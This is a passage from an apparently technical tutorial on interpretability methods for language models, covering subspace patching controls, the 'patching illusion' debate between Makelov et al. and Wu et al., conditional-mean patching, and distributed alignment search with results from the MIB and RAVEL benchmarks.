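Another control is to patch the subspace of an unrelated concept. In Tang and colleagues' study of learning from examples, a subspace from an unrelated task had almost no effect. In arithmetic, one could patch the subspace of the second number's tens digit and see whether the answer's last digit changes. It shouldn't, because the last digit doesn't depend on the tens digits. If it changes about as often as when one patches the last digit's own subspace, the two subspaces probably share directions that matter for other reasons.

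Random subspaces can also be too harsh a control. In the small bracket models, removing a random subspace lowered accuracy substantially, whereas removing a subspace of the same rank that encoded the distance between brackets had almost no effect. Activations in those models have at most 64 coordinates, so even a random subspace of rank 8 takes up at least an eighth of the space and probably overlaps with directions that the model's accuracy depends on.

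### Unnatural activations and backup copies

An intervention can produce an activation that never occurs in normal use. In the circle example, ablation moves the activation close to the centre, where no digit lies. Patching puts it on the circle, but the activation then combines a last digit of 8 with a units partial product of 21, which is impossible. If the model then answers incorrectly, it may be because later layers handle unfamiliar activations badly, not because they needed the digit.

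One check is to compare the edited activation's distance from the nearest real activation with typical distances between real activations. Another is to look at the wrong answers. If ablating the last digit's subspace changes the answer from 391 to 398 or 394, the model has probably lost only that digit, whereas a comma in place of the number means the intervention has broken something more general. Tiwari and colleagues checked whether the model still answered "True" or "False" and found that it always did.

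Backup copies can cause the opposite error by hiding a real effect. If a model stores a carry in two places and either copy is enough, ablating one changes nothing even though the model uses both.

Ablating the full centroid subspace removes some backup copies of a concept. If one activation contains two copies of the carry along different directions, the centroids differ along both, so the ablation removes both. It doesn't remove copies at other tokens, copies that later layers recompute, or copies that change the spread of the activations but not their mean. Ablating the concept at every later layer and at all relevant tokens would remove the first two kinds, but it would also disturb the model more. Kumar and colleagues changed activations at only one token and one layer, and they note that showing a concept is necessary would require removing every form of it at once.

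### The patching illusion

A patch can change the answer exactly as intended even if the model doesn't normally use the patched subspace. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, showed that such a patch can combine two directions. One varies with the concept but doesn't affect the output. The other is dormant, meaning that the activation has about the same value along it on every input, although changing that value could change the output.

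Their toy network takes a number x, computes three hidden values and adds them up with weights. With one sign changed to match the reply discussed below, it is

hidden values = (x, 0, x) and output = 0·h₁ + 2h₂ + h₃ = x.

Only h₃ carries information to the output. The output does not depend on h₁, and h₂ is dormant because it is always 0. For x = 1 the hidden values are (1, 0, 1), and for x = 5 they are (5, 0, 5).

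Patching h₁ alone from the second input into the first has no effect because the output ignores it. Patching h₂ alone has none because it is 0 in both. But patching along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which combines them, gives

(1, 0, 1) + 2 × (1, 1, 0) = (3, 2, 1), with output 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

The output exactly matches the donor's, although the patch never changed h₃. The difference in h₁ has moved h₂ to a value it never normally takes.

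Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 Small. The model had to complete sentences that introduce Mary and John and then describe John giving a drink to someone, so the right answer is "Mary". They trained a direction to carry the order of the two names, and patched it between sentences that differed only in that order. In the hidden values of a feed-forward layer, the patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%. When they removed the part of the direction that doesn't affect the layer's output, the reduction fell to 13.5%. Patching all of the layer's hidden values slightly increased the preference.

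A direction trained in the residual stream performed much better. It reduced the preference by 140.7%, enough to reverse it on average. With the part that the relevant attention heads ignore removed, the direction still reduced the preference by 127.5%. Makelov and colleagues therefore recommend working in the residual stream, since a signal can bypass a single feed-forward layer but not the residual stream.

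Centroid subspaces are partly protected from this illusion. Activations along a dormant direction have the same mean for every value of the concept, so the differences between exact centroids have no component along it. In the toy network, the hidden values differ only along (1, 0, 1), and patching along that direction gives the ordinary activation (5, 0, 5). Sampling error can still add a small dormant component. Whitened directions are less protected. In the earlier two-coordinate example, patching along the LDA direction (1, 2) also shifts x₂, whose mean is the same in both groups.

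### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) accept Makelov et al.'s mathematics but reject the word "illusion". They regard the results as facts about how networks distribute information over many units.

They also argue that the test for an illusion can reject a good explanation. The test removes the part of a direction that the output ignores and checks whether the patch still works. In the toy network, the correct direction is h₃, (0, 0, 1), but the test leaves only (0, 0.4, 0.2) of it. Patching with that remainder raises the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of to 5, only 20% of the intended change. By the same calculation, the misleading direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 keeps 40%, so it scores higher on the test than the correct one.

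However, this result depends on not rescaling the remainder to length 1. Wu and colleagues write that rescaling would make the loss larger, but it restores the full output of 5 for both the honest and the misleading direction. The toy network's single output responds to only one direction, so the test can't distinguish the two directions, whether or not the remainder is rescaled. The test is more informative in GPT-2 Small, where the feed-forward layer's output responds to hundreds of directions.

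Their criticism of the experiments is stronger. The feed-forward direction changed the model's answer in only about 4% of cases, compared with 70% for the residual-stream direction in their own replication. They consider 4% a failure to find anything. The 46.7% figure measures how much the model's preference for the correct name fell, and that preference can fall by half without changing any answers. For example, it halves if the correct name's probability drops from 0.505 to 0.5025.

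Makelov and colleagues had also patched along a single direction to change facts that GPT-2 XL recalls, such as the city where the Eiffel Tower is. They trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction only has to produce the donor's answer and probably wouldn't work for other facts.

Neither paper disputes that a successful patch can work through a direction that is normally dormant. This matters more for understanding how the model usually calculates than for changing its answers. The two papers agree in practice more than their titles suggest, and Atticus Geiger is an author of both. An experimenter can avoid most of the disputed cases by patching the residual stream, testing on new problems and counting changed answers.

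### Patching with conditional means

A single donor contributes more than the concept. If the last digit's subspace also contains some information about the size of the answer, patching from 34 × 12 brings in the size of 408 along with its 8. An experimenter can reduce this by patching in a centroid:

h → h + PPᵀ(μᵥ − h)

where μᵥ is the mean activation over all problems with value v. With v = 8, this is an average over many products that end in 8, so whatever varies independently of the last digit averages out. Anything correlated with the last digit remains, which is the same limitation the centroids have when they define the subspace.

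The choice of average determines what the experiment tests. A per-digit average is taken over all problems whose answers have the same digit in a given position. If patching it in changes that digit of the output without changing the others, the model probably represents the digits separately. A full-answer average is taken only over problems with exactly the same answer, so patching it in can change the output to that answer even if the model stores the answer as a whole.

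Full-answer averages work better for sums than for products. Among ordered pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 99, a hundred have the sum 99, but only 23 × 17 and 17 × 23 give the product 391. Averaging for 391 is therefore little different from using a single donor.

Averages can also fail where a single donor works. If the digits' directions rotate with the tens digit, as in Yan's three-digit additions, the per-digit averages can be nearly identical, and patching them in then amounts to ablation. Averaging separately for each combination of tens and units digits avoids this. All three versions are therefore worth running, with the single donor as a check that the subspace has any effect.

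Another option is to add the difference between two centroids, μ₈ − μ₁, instead of replacing the coordinates. This preserves each problem's offset from its centroid, so the result may be closer to a real activation. It works less well when the circle's orientation varies between problems, because the same shift is wrong for most problems.

### Training a subspace on interventions

The centroid method finds a subspace first and tests it afterwards. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, instead trains the subspace to make patching succeed. The experimenter writes down how the calculation should work, uses it to predict the answer after each patch, and adjusts the orthonormal columns of P to minimise the average of

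−log(probability of the predicted answer after the patch).

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, applies this to the carry in two-digit addition. For example, 17 + 25 = 42 has a carry and 30 + 47 = 77 does not. When the carry from the second sum is patched into the first, the tens digits still add up to 3 and the units digit is still 2, so the predicted answer is 32. The score is the percentage of patches after which the model gives the predicted answer.

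Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report these scores for the carry, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets:

| What the patch copies | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Directions trained with DAS | 54 (65) | 31 (35) |
| Selected coordinates | 47 (58) | 33 (43) |
| Selected principal components | 37 (56) | 32 (44) |
| Selected sparse-autoencoder features | 38 (55) | 32 (44) |
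| The whole activation | 35 (45) | 29 (35) |

Even directions trained for this purpose succeed only 65% of the time at Llama's best layer. Copying the whole activation, which doesn't isolate the carry, succeeds 45% of the time, probably because some test pairs don't require isolating it. These results are some evidence for a carry subspace in Llama, but it is far from a complete explanation of how the model adds. In Gemma, the trained directions do no better than copying the whole activation. Gemma answered only 65% of the additions correctly, although the test leaves out the problems it got wrong.

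Patching a concept's subspace should also leave other variables unchanged. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that tests this with facts about cities, people, verbs, objects and occupations. For example, if an experimenter patches the "continent" subspace from Tokyo into Paris, the model should place Paris in Asia but still say that it is in France. The benchmark averages a "cause" score for changing the target variable and an "isolate" score for preserving the others.

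On Llama 2 7B, with cities and other items that the methods hadn't seen in training, DAS scored 56.5%, and a version of DAS trained on both requirements at once scored 60.1%. Copying the whole activation scored 40.5%, principal components 39.5%, sparse autoencoders 48.6% and a linear probe 48.8%. The centroid SVD wasn't tested. The linear probe is the closest tested method to it, since both use labels but not the model's output.

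Arad and colleagues report higher results for Llama 3.1 8B. At the best layer, DAS scored 83% for continents, 64% for countries and 70% for languages. Adding a simple non-linear step raised these to 89%, 79% and 79%, but made no difference for the carry. They warn that a flexible non-linear method can find almost any variable, including ones the model doesn't compute, and that such gains need further checks.

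The same two requirements would improve the test of the answer digit. After patching 34 × 12 into 23 × 17, the cause score would measure how often the last digit becomes 8, and the isolate score would measure how often the first two digits stay at 39. An answer of 398 would pass both, while 408 would pass only the first.

DAS trains its subspace on the model's output, so it can find directions that the centroids miss, but it can also find dormant ones. The centroid SVD doesn't use the output, so a successful patch is more independent evidence that the model uses the subspace, though the subspace may include directions that the model ignores. If DAS does much better on new problems, the experimenter can project its directions onto the full centroid subspace, orthonormalise the result and patch again. If the advantage disappears, it came from directions along which the concept's averages don't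 differ, and a dormant pathway is one possible explanation.
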